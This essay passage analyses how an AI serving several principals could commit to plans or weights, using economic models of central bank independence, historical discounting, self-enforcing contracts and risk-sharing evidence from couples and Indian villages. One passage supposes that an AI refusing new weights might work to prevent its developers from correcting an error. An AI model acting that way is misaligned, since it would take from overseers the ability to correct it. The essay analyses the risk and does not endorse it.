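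Economists disagree about how far these results show cause and effect. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog calls the link from independence to credibility causal. The study behind the post measured credibility by how close inflation came to official targets, and found that a reform of average size raised it by 6% after ten years. But governments don't adopt reforms at random. A country may give its central bank independence because voters have already turned against inflation, in which case inflation might have fallen anyway.

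Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, raise a related objection to indices based on central bank laws. Laws seldom change, so most studies compare countries, which also differ in culture, politics and economic history. A government can also interfere informally while the laws stay the same. For two decades, India's central bank governors had received a two-year extension after their first three years. In 2016, the governor, Raghuram Rajan, left without one after public attacks on him.

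Bolhuis and colleagues therefore looked at the governors themselves. They collected 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and used news reports to decide which were politically motivated. After such a change was announced, short-term interest rates fell, while inflation and economic growth rose. This is the temptation Kydland and Prescott described, because breaking the commitment helps at first. Expectations of long-term inflation also rose, by half a point to one point within two years, but only when the new governor held unorthodox views.

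Bolhuis and colleagues had to judge which changes of governor were political, and most of the political ones happened in a handful of countries. They adjust for earlier economic trends, but a government that replaces its governor may also have been about to loosen policy in other ways. Their results make it likely that political interference raises inflation, at least for a while, but are weaker evidence that a statute prevents it. Long-term inflation expectations ran further above target in countries where political replacements were common, but they found no such pattern for legal independence.

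Eijffinger and de Haan report in *Central bank independence* that the legal independence of central banks has risen considerably in almost all countries. Yet *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites case studies from many countries in which governments dismissed central bank governors before their terms ended. The equivalent question for a shared AI is who can retrain or replace it, regardless of its written rules.

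### Concrete, vetoes and notice periods

Irreversible investment is the firmest commitment device because nobody can undo it. In the valley, the dam with extra concrete, which scored 9 for A and 1 for B, had a weighted score of 6.6 at the first weights, just ahead of the mixed scheme's 6.5.

That comparison left out the possibility of bad news. Suppose engineers may discover the fault line, which cuts the dam's value to A by 8 but doesn't affect the mixed scheme. An entrenched dam would then be worth 1 to each principal, and the AI could not change the plan. If the chance of a fault is above 1 in 56, the mixed scheme is the better choice. An ordinary promise to finish the dam unless a fault is found would avoid most of this loss, but only if somebody can be trusted to say whether there is a fault.

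An amendment threshold commits the AI to a plan but still allows the plan to be changed. Suppose the AI may abandon a project only if both principals consent, and they can compensate each other in units that both value equally. If the weights swap when the dam is half built, A would lose 9 from conversion and B would gain 5. B can't fully compensate A, so the AI finishes the dam. If there is a fault line, A would lose only 1 and B would still gain 5, so B can compensate A for agreeing. The threshold therefore blocks a conversion prompted only by the shift in power and allows one prompted by the facts, without anyone having to classify the change.

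Its weakness is that A can hold out. A knows that B gains 5 and may demand nearly all of it, or the two may argue until the money runs out. With many principals, requiring a two-thirds majority makes it harder for any one of them to hold out and still stops the weights from swinging between two near-equal blocs. It also preserves the initial weights, which is a drawback if they were unfair.

Delaying when new weights take effect requires nobody's consent. If they take effect a year after the vote and a dam takes less than a year to finish, the AI completes any dam already under way and can apply B's larger weight to its next project. The delay also means that B can safely contribute the 4 units required for the joint project, if the AI will divide the yield before any new weights could apply.

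But a notice period also gives the losing side a last chance to get its project started. After the principals vote for the swap, the AI keeps its weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for another year, and if the valley is still empty, it will start a dam before the weights change. A delay therefore works best with a ban on starting large projects during the notice period.

### Dividing the valley

The principals could instead divide the land and budget equally and each run their own AI, which would leave no weights to revise. Suppose A then builds a small dam and B a small wetland, and each principal gets a value of 6. The mixed scheme would have given each 6.5, so each loses 0.5 by using separate engineers and building smaller works. The outcome scores 6 whatever the weights are.

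Division also helps when one principal is more patient than the other. If Constantine and Patience could split their consumption into separate accounts, each would keep to a plan without having to overrule the other. Division also discourages B from building on the flood plain, because B would have to pay 5 for its own levees to gain 3.

Some goods can't be divided, however. Half a dam may hold no water, and two owners of one river still affect each other. The principals also lose what they could have gained by pooling resources or betting on the river's flow. Somebody also has to enforce the division, and a court that can redraw the shares every year has the same power over the principals as a committee that can change the weights.

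### Letting the past fade

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis proposes two milder commitments that keep the first period's preferences from determining what happens in all the others. Both rely on a planner who discounts the future caring little about distant events. By the first day's standards, an agent that plays for one day and then works for 30 does better than one that works every day forever, whatever the first agent does after those 31 days.

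Under $N$-step commitment, the agent keeps its consistent plan for $N$ steps and then resets its weights to their starting values. Each block of $N$ steps has its own dictator. In the work-and-play example, the agent plays once at the start of every block.

The length of the block matters. In the valley where A had a discount factor of 0.5 and B had one of 0.9, the AI began a wetland and had to decide in year three whether to convert it. If the weights reset every three years, A's weight returns to 0.7 just as the AI makes that decision, and it converts the wetland. With four-year blocks, the AI finishes the wetland.

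Historical discounting avoids the sudden reset. The agent stores a running weight $y_i$ for each objective and updates it after every step:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\left[y_i\,\frac{\beta_i}{\beta}\right] + (1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the discount factor of objective $i$, $\beta$ is the agent's overall discount factor, and $w_i$ is the weight the present generation would choose if it were starting afresh. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. The rule is the fully consistent one when $\eta = 1$, and each generation ignores its predecessors when $\eta = 0$. For values in between, the first generation starts with nearly full control and gradually loses it.

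Pitis tests the rule on an agent whose tastes change. Over the first ten steps, its taste changes from play to occasional play, which is rewarding only after a period without play. The last column shows the value of the resulting course of action, judged by the agent's tastes at the first step.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
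| 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At 0.95, the first period gets almost 99% of its best possible result, and later generations still occasionally get the play they want. At 1.00, the first period gains only another 0.037, and later generations never get the play they want. These figures come from a toy problem with steep discounting. A first generation that cared more about the distant future would lose more at 0.95.

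In the valley example, suppose $\eta = 0.9$ and the AI's own discount factor is 0.9, the higher of its principals' two, which is one option Pitis mentions. A's share of the weight falls from 0.7 to 0.41 by year three, well below the 0.64 at which the AI would convert the wetland, so the AI keeps its plan. A's share eventually settles at about 0.32, so its impatience doesn't permanently deprive it of influence. Under the fully consistent rule, its share would have been less than 1% after ten years.

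The same rule can slow a shift of power. If A and B are equally patient and the weights swap from 0.7/0.3 to 0.3/0.7, the AI's running weight on A moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward 0.3 at each step. It takes 19 steps to fall below 5/14, the threshold at which the AI would convert a half-built dam. With monthly steps, the AI could finish most of a two-year project in that time.

### What flexibility is worth

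Every device so far has a drawback when circumstances change in a way that only the decision-maker can see. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) quantify this drawback in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. In their model, a person divides a fixed income between spending $c$ now and saving $k$ for later. A random need $\theta$, which nobody else can observe, changes how valuable spending now is. In advance, the person wants to maximise the expected value of $\theta U(c) + W(k)$, where $U$ and $W$ are the utilities of spending and saving. When the time comes, they instead maximise $\theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$, with $\beta$ below 1, and so spend too much. The person can commit only by removing some of the later choices.

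The model closely fits a reweighting. Suppose an AI with equal weights on A and B will have 90 units to divide between them next year. Each principal's utility is the logarithm of what it receives, with A's utility multiplied by A's need, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. By then, B's weight will have dropped to four fifths of A's, so $\beta$ is 0.8. Only the AI will know how great A's need is.

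| Arrangement | A gets, at a need of 0.5 | At a need of 1 | At a need of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division at equal weights | 30 | 45 | 54 |
| Fixed even split | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| AI free to use the new weights | 34.6 | 50 | 58.7 |
| AI free, but B gets at least 40 | 34.6 | 50 | 50 |

The free AI responds to A's need but always gives A too much. The even split favours neither side but ignores A's need. Judged at equal weights, the free AI achieves 44% of the possible improvement over the even split, and the AI with a guaranteed minimum for B achieves 67%. The minimum is set at 40 so that A's cap of 50 is the right amount for A's average need (1.25) in the half of cases where the minimum binds.

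If B's later weight were only half of A's, the best minimum would be 45, which would bind in every case and leave the AI no discretion. Discretion becomes less valuable as the difference between the earlier and later weights grows relative to the variation in need.

Amador and colleagues give the exact condition under which a simple minimum is the best arrangement of all. If $f$ is the probability density of the need and $F(\theta)$ is the chance that the need is no greater than $\theta$, then

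$$F(\theta) + (1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

must never fall as $\theta$ rises, up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. For a smooth density this means that great needs must not become rare too quickly. At $\beta = 0.8$, the density may fall by at most about 6% for each 1% rise in the need. When the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, for instance one that also forbids a stretch of middling choices. The condition holds for many common distributions, and for nearly all of them when the bias is slight.

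Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two other results in the paper. They showed that the best arrangement sometimes deliberately wastes resources, even when there are only two possible levels of need. The waste can discourage exaggerating the need.

If someone can check the AI's claims, the minimum need not be absolute. Halac and Yared show in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* that when audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The AI may choose freely up to the limit. If the limit binds badly enough, it may instead ask for an audit and take the efficient action. In the example, an audit that confirmed a need of 1.5 would let A have 54 units instead of 50. The alternative is to write every exception into the rule beforehand, but in work on government budgets they observe that no fiscal constitution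 can provide for every shock.

### Whether earlier principals may bind later ones

A commitment device that works perfectly can still be hard to justify to the people it binds. A binding plan to build the dam scores 7.6 by the old weights and 4.4 by the new ones. B, whose interests now count for more, gets 2 from it but would get 7 if the AI were free to convert the dam.

The best argument for binding is that later principals may gain from it. A complete ban on binding successors rules out the combined dam and wetland, worth 9 to A and 8 to B, and the joint project that B refused to join.

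Forbidding lasting agreements also fails to leave successors free. Earlier principals would still have good reason to bind them by cruder methods, which often cost more. Governments that expect to lose office can run up debts, and the AI in the valley could pour concrete. A generation that claims the right to overturn its predecessors' plans also makes its own wetland unsafe, because later generations can claim the same right.

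However, later principals may never have agreed to the old weights. A town's new residents did not vote for them, and they may only reflect who had the most power when the town first bought the AI. In that case, a binding plan would preserve an advantage that nobody could defend on its merits. Later principals also usually know more about the river, and perhaps about what matters.

These objections are strongest for long plans. Holding the loser to a three-year plan is ordinary contract enforcement if the same two principals agreed to it and both understood the terms. But a fifty-year plan should at least leave the later residents better off than they would have been without it. The combined scheme does this when compared with the mixed scheme, but the dam does not, because B gets 2 instead of 6.5.

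### When the original weights were a mistake

Suppose the developers typed the weights in the wrong order, so A should have had 0.3, and they discover this when the dam is half built. At the correct weights, converting the dam scores 5.2 and finishing it scores 4.4, so a commitment to finish lowers the score by 0.8. The loss is modest because the money already spent on the dam can't be recovered either way.

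Committing the AI to its weights loses much more value. Every new project it starts will be a dam worth 4.4 instead of a wetland worth 7.6, a loss of 3.2. After ten such projects, the total loss from the typing error is 32 units. There is therefore a good case for letting the AI finish projects it has begun, but only a weak case for making its weights permanent.

It also matters where the commitment sits. The principals can promise each other not to change the weights in the middle of a project, and if they find an error they can release each other from the promise. An AI that itself refuses new weights gives them no such chance. It would treat the correction of an error and a grab for power alike, since both lower the score of its plan by its present weights. Such an AI may even work to prevent the correction. (Making the AI indifferent to revision removes that motive, but leaves the protection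 of the project to others.)

### Binding the procedure

The principals could instead keep the weights revisable and commit only to a procedure for changing them. They might agree that the weights can change once every three years, after a year's notice and by a two-thirds vote, and that new weights apply only to new projects. B would then know the earliest date a reweighting could affect a joint project's yield, and the AI would never convert a dam because of a vote.

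This protects projects already under way, but it doesn't protect the principals from swings between projects. The two towns that competed for the regional council would still have done better to bind the AI to the mixed scheme. But a binding plan would have lost the benefit of the year of moral study. It is therefore better to bind the procedure when the principals expect to learn something, and the plan when they expect only to take turns in power.

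If the developer can shorten the notice period or lower the threshold by itself, it can still change the weights, but in two steps instead of one. The principals could make the procedure harder to amend than the weights, or let an outside body veto amendments, as some countries do for their constitutions. They would still need an exception for errors like the swapped weights, and someone to decide when it applies, because B will be tempted to call any reweighting in its own favour a correction.

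## Agreements that last without being binding

A two-thirds rule or a notice period needs somebody to enforce it. Without enforcement, an agreement lasts only while every principal would rather keep it than leave or bargain again. It can break down even if the weights never change and nothing unexpected happens.

### A bargain that goes out of date

Suppose A and B share an AI for a three-year project that earns 6 units in the first year, 8 in the second and 6 in the third. Either can leave at the start of any year and work alone. They divide the earnings by the Nash solution, which here gives each party what it could get alone plus half of their joint gain from staying together.

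| Start of | Still to be earned | A could get alone | B could get alone | A's share by the Nash solution | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Year 2 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Year 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The initial bargain gives A 12 units and B 8. The obvious way to deliver these amounts is to divide each year's earnings 60:40. But after one year A has 8.4 units still to come, and a new bargain would give it 9, so A wants to renegotiate. After two years B has 2.4 units still to come but could get 3 by leaving, which would reduce A's share in the last year from 3.6 to 1.

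Petrosyan and Yeung, in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, credit Haurie (1976) with pointing out this flaw in the Nash solution while studying differential games, in which several players steer a system continuously over time. Petrosyan and Yeung add that fixed weights don't prevent the problem. Even if players agree on weights at the start and maximise the weighted sum of their payoffs, one of them may find halfway through that its remaining payoff is smaller than what it would get alone.

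It is also not enough to promise that, at every date, the plan will be Pareto-efficient from then on. Petrosyan (2015), in *Time-consistency*, considers a moving point and three parties who each want it to finish as near as possible to their own target. If all three targets are too far away to reach in time, the efficient paths run straight towards them at full speed. If the point switches from one efficient path to another, the turn wastes part of its journey, and some other path would have brought it nearer to every target. The converted dam fits this pattern, because both finishing and converting were efficient once the dam was half built.

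### Paying each party as its position changes

Petrosyan's remedy is to schedule the payments so that what each party has still to come always equals its current bargaining share. If $\varphi_i(t)$ is party $i$'s share of the remaining value at date $t$ and $\delta$ is the discount factor, the payment at that date is

$$\varphi_i(t) - \delta\,\varphi_i(t+1)$$

Without discounting, $\delta$ is 1. A's share of the remaining value falls from 12 to 9 over the first year, so the AI gives 3 units to A.

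| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to A | 12 − 9 = 3 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Paid to B | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Earned | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The totals are the same as under the 60:40 division, but now neither party gains by reopening the bargain, because a new one would give it exactly what it is already due. Each year's payments also equal that year's earnings, since the two shares always add up to the value that remains.

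Petrosyan and Yeung give another schedule for parties who only need a reason not to leave. It pays each party the amount by which its outside option (what it could get alone) has fallen, plus an equal instalment of its total gain from cooperating. A's outside option falls by 1 in the first year, and its gain of 4 comes in three instalments of 1.33, so A receives 2.33. At every date, A still has its outside option plus the unpaid instalments to come, so staying is always at least as good as leaving. However, the payments no longer match the earnings, so the AI pays out 4.67 of the 6 units earned in the first year and has to save the rest.

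Both schedules require the parties to foresee how their positions will change, and may also require a party to pay money in. If B's share of the remaining value rose from 5 to 6 over a year, B's payment for that year would be −1, and B might not have the money or trust the AI to return it. In *Cooperation Enforcing in Multistage Multicriteria Game*, Kuzyutin, Lipko and colleagues designed a refined schedule to avoid negative payments.

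### Weights that move only when someone would leave

When outside options change unpredictably, the parties can instead agree on a rule for adjusting the weights. Thomas and Worrall (1988) worked out such a rule for wages in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*. They studied a firm and a worker who can both walk away at any time and trade at the market wage, which varies at random. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so ideally the firm would pay a constant wage. But the worker would quit if the market wage rose far enough, and the firm would replace him if it fell far enough. In the best contract that neither side ever wants to break, each market wage has a range of acceptable contract wages around it. The contract wage changes only when it is outside the current range, and then by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

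For a shared AI, the same rule applies to the weights. The AI keeps a running number $\lambda_i$ for each principal, which starts at that principal's original weight. At each date it updates the numbers and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_i(t-1) + \nu_i(t), \qquad w_i(t) = \frac{\lambda_i(t)}{\sum_j \lambda_j(t)}$$

The addition $\nu_i(t)$ is zero for a principal who would stay anyway. For one who would otherwise leave, it is just large enough to make staying as good as leaving. The AI doesn't take the addition back when the principal is no longer tempted to leave.

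Suppose the AI divides 100 units between A and B in each of two years. Their utilities are logarithmic, so each receives units in proportion to its weight, and neither discounts the second year. They start with equal weights. Then A gets an offer of 72 units this year and 50 next year if it leaves. With logarithmic utility, A compares the products of the two years' amounts, and 72 × 50 = 60 × 60 = 3,600. The AI can therefore keep A by giving it 60 units in both years. To do this, it raises A's number from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes A's weight 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

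| Way of keeping A | A gets | B gets | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A's weight this year only | 72, then 50 | 28, then 50 | 3,600 | 1,400 |
| Raise A's weight and keep it there | 60, then 60 | 40, then 40 | 3,600 | 1,600 |

B is better off with the lasting change, even though it seems more generous to A. Promising A something next year reduces what B must give up this year, and B prefers two moderate years to a terrible one and a good one.

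The table below shows an example of how the weights change over a longer period. The middle column gives the range of weights on A at which both principals would stay. These ranges are invented to keep the example simple, but in the full theory they depend on what each principal expects from the rule in the future.

| Year | What happens | Range for A's weight | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing unusual | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.50 |
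| 2 | A gets a good offer | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The offer lapses | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | B gets a good offer | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | The offer lapses | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.45 |

By year 5 A's offer no longer affects the weight, because B's later offer moved the weight to the edge of a new range. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, show more generally that whenever one of two parties is about to leave, the future course of their agreement depends only on the situation at that moment.

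Like Pitis's work-and-play agent, an AI that follows this rule has to store its weights, because years 1, 3 and 5 offer identical choices but A's weight is different in each. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) explains this through the Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning one step at a time, which assumes that the best continuation depends only on the present state. The equation fails when today's choices have to honour promises made earlier to keep somebody from leaving. Marcet and Marimon restore a step-by-step method by adding a variable to the state, and the running numbers $\lambda_i$ serve as that variable here.

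The weights don't always record a promise completely. Cole and Kubler, in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries, and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, point out that the method breaks down when the frontier of efficient outcomes has straight stretches, and they extend it to cover this case. The valley's frontier has such a stretch at a weight of 0.5625 on A, where the dam, the mixed scheme and any lottery between them score the same. An AI that had promised A an 80% chance of the dam would have to store the promise separately, because the weight would be the same for a 20% chance.

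### When sharing power pays

Ligon and colleagues note that their rule also covers a model of politics by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in which two parties alternate in office at random and the one in office decides how to divide a fixed amount. The party in office could take everything, but it shares because it expects to be out of office later. Its share depends on its past support as well as its present power.

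This is close to the case of the two towns and the regional council. Suppose a fair vote each year gives one town control of the AI's whole budget of 10 units, and each town's utility is the square root of what it gets. If the winner always takes everything, a town's utility is 3.16 in years it wins and 0 in years it loses, or 1.58 on average. If they always share equally, each town's utility is 2.24 every year. Suppose also that once a town takes everything, it can never expect to share again. Taking everything then gains it 0.93 this year but loses it an average of about 0.65 in every later year, so an equal split holds if the towns' yearly discount factor is at least 0.59.

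Less patient towns can still agree to an unequal split. At a discount factor of 0.5, the winner won't accept equal shares, but it will accept keeping 6.4 units and giving up 3.6. The average utility is then 2.21 a year, nearly as high as under equal sharing. The towns get most of the benefit of insuring each other against shifts of power without a binding agreement.

How much patience an agreement needs depends on the risks. In an example from Ligon and colleagues, two households with logarithmic utility each have a 10% chance every year of losing half their income, and the only penalty for breaking the agreement is that it ends. If the discount factor is above 0.965, they eventually insure each other fully. Between 0.855 and 0.965 they insure each other partly, and below 0.855 no agreement survives. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, found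 more generally that sufficiently patient people share all their risk in the long run, while for less patient people the best possible agreement always leaves some risk unshared.

Both towns would lose by carrying out the threat to end all sharing, so after a breach they would want to forgive and start again. A town that foresees this has less to fear from breaking the agreement. Ligon and colleagues propose a milder punishment, in which the parties go on sharing efficiently but on the worst terms the offender would accept. The innocent party then has no reason to renegotiate, because it already has the best terms it could get.

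A known end date makes sharing harder to sustain. In the last year the winning town has nothing to gain by sharing, so it takes everything. Both towns know this the year before, so sharing in that year can't earn any future reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A penalty from outside the agreement, such as lost reputation, can keep the towns sharing. Two companies that hire a shared AI on a fixed five-year contract would need such a penalty, or at least a fair chance of renewal.

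### Evidence from couples

Marriage is a natural test of non-binding agreements, because spouses pool resources for years and either can usually leave. Economists model a couple as maximising a weighted sum of the spouses' utilities, and study what changes the weights.

| Commitment | Does present news move the weights? | Does past news still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Full: the couple keep their original plan | No | No |
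| Limited: they adjust only when one would leave | Yes, if it is large enough | Yes |
| None: they bargain afresh each time | Yes | No |

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, used the Consumer Expenditure Survey to test whether American couples are fully committed. If they are, news that improves one spouse's position should not change how the couple share their consumption. The data strongly rejected full commitment.

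*Household Sharing and Commitment* (Lise and Yamada, 2019) uses unusually detailed data that follow the same households over time and record each spouse's own spending, leisure, paid work and housework. The wages spouses could expect when they married strongly affected how they divided these afterwards. In their 2014 working paper, Lise and Yamada reported that unexpected changes in relative wages during the marriage moved the weight on the wife's interests about half as much as differences expected at marriage did, and that only large changes had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that spouses insure each other against small shocks and renegotiate after large ones, as limited commitment predicts.

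Both tests can rule out only full commitment, because couples who bargain afresh every year would also respond to present news. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, made this criticism and also looked for the effects of past news, using two decades of data on married couples from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey. After allowing for the ordinary effects of wages and wealth on work, they found that when one spouse's wage rose unexpectedly, that spouse worked less and the other worked more. Wage shocks from several periods earlier had the same effects. The results are inconsistent with both full commitment and fresh bargaining.

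The most informative detail is that the other spouse works more. One would expect both spouses to take more leisure when their household becomes richer, so the extra work suggests that power has shifted between them. Belloc found a similar pattern in Japanese data on inheritances, where the heirs' partners consumed less afterwards, although the household had more money.

But couples varied widely around the average. Many in the American data behaved as if fully committed, with no sign that wage shocks changed their weights. Married people also have affection, children and divorce law to keep them together, so whether their agreements last may depend less on calculation than it does in the model.

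### Evidence from Indian villages

Farmers in poor villages insure each other informally. A household with a bad harvest receives gifts or loans from its neighbours, without written contracts or a court to enforce repayment. If the insurance were complete, a household's consumption would depend only on the village's total income. Townsend (1994) found that in three villages in southern India, a household's own income also affected its consumption, though less than it would if nobody shared.

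Ligon and colleagues tested whether the freedom to stop sharing could explain this. They used six years of records on food and clothing for 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara. For each of four models, they calculated the correlation between the logarithm of predicted consumption and the real figures (1 would be a perfect correlation).

| Village | No sharing | Full sharing | Weights return to their original values when possible | Weights stay where the last change left them |
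|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 0.659 | 0.600 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Shirapur | 0.491 | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.616 |
| Kanzara | 0.592 | 0.685 | 0.745 | 0.756 |

Both models that let households leave did better than the other two. The rule that keeps each change in place did best, but its lead over the rule that undoes changes is small, and it had an extra parameter to fit. So the village data are good evidence that limited commitment matters and weaker evidence that changes to the weights persist.

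The model could also reproduce how consumption responds to income, but not while matching the inequality between rich and poor households. In the data, when a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed by about 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to such changes, it predicted about 13% in all three villages, which is close for two of them but less than half the real figure for Aurepalle. It also predicted much more inequality than the villages had. When they fitted it to the level of consumption instead, the predicted inequality was more accurate, but the predicted response to income almost vanished.

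Savings may be part of the trouble. To keep the calculations manageable, Ligon and colleagues assumed that villagers couldn't save, and scaled down incomes to match. Yet recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption, so either the villagers saved a great deal or the survey measured income or consumption badly.

### What a shared AI could copy

An AI is better placed than a village to keep this kind of agreement. It can store an exact running number for each principal, along with the offers that changed it, so no one has to remember who helped whom. If it controls a budget, it can make Petrosyan's payments as they fall due. It could also publish the rule, so that principals know in advance that a rival's good offer will reduce what they get only by as much as is needed to keep the rival in the agreement.

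Payments are especially useful when a project is hard to divide. Suppose the finished dam is worth 10 units to A and only 2 to B, but B could get 4 by leaving when the dam is half built, which would stop the work. If the AI can act only by raising B's weight, its only option is to convert the dam, which gives A 1 and B 7. If the principals can pay each other in units that both value equally, A can pay B 2 units and the AI can finish the dam, which leaves A with 8 and B with 4, so A loses 2 units instead of 9.

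The record needs protection. A principal who accepts a lower share now for a higher one later relies on the stored numbers, and a developer who can edit the weights can probably edit those too. Giving every principal a copy would make tampering visible but wouldn't prevent it.

Outside offers are also easy to exaggerate. A false offer in the two-year example would bring A 10 extra units each year, and in a longer agreement A would keep the gain until B had a good enough offer of its own. The AI would have to ask for proof, or ignore doubtful offers and risk losing a principal whose offer was real. Even honest principals have a reason to spend resources improving their alternatives. Theloudis and colleagues note that weak commitment leads couples to invest in private assets instead of common ones, and companies sharing an AI might similarly each pay to keep a rival system ready.

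If outside options change quickly, the rule does little to keep the weights steady. A firm that can switch to a better model every few months will keep pushing the weights to the edge of a new range, and at some point no weights may satisfy everybody. Rapid change also makes the arrangement less certain to continue, which has the same effect as impatience. Two towns with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain an equal split if they were sure to keep sharing the AI. If the arrangement has only a 60% chance of continuing each year, their effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, below the 0.59 that an equal split requires.

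When an AI has more than two principals, some of them may leave together. Bold criticises the standard models in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* for assuming that a whole group can coordinate but a smaller group within it cannot. Three departments might each prefer staying to leaving alone, but do better still by leaving together and setting up their own shared system. The AI would therefore have to check the alternatives open to every possible group of principals.

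The rule is least suitable for principals who cannot leave. Residents of a town whose only water supply runs through the AI have no real outside option, and neither do future generations or the moral theories represented in a moral parliament. If A can leave and B cannot, A's weight can only go up. Offers that would justify weights of 0.6, then 0.55, then 0.7 leave A's weight at 0.7, and it never falls back. B loses influence with each rise and cannot reverse it. The agreement is stable because B has no way to break it. A guaranteed minimum weight would protect B, but it would have to be binding, and A would leave if its outside offers became good enough.
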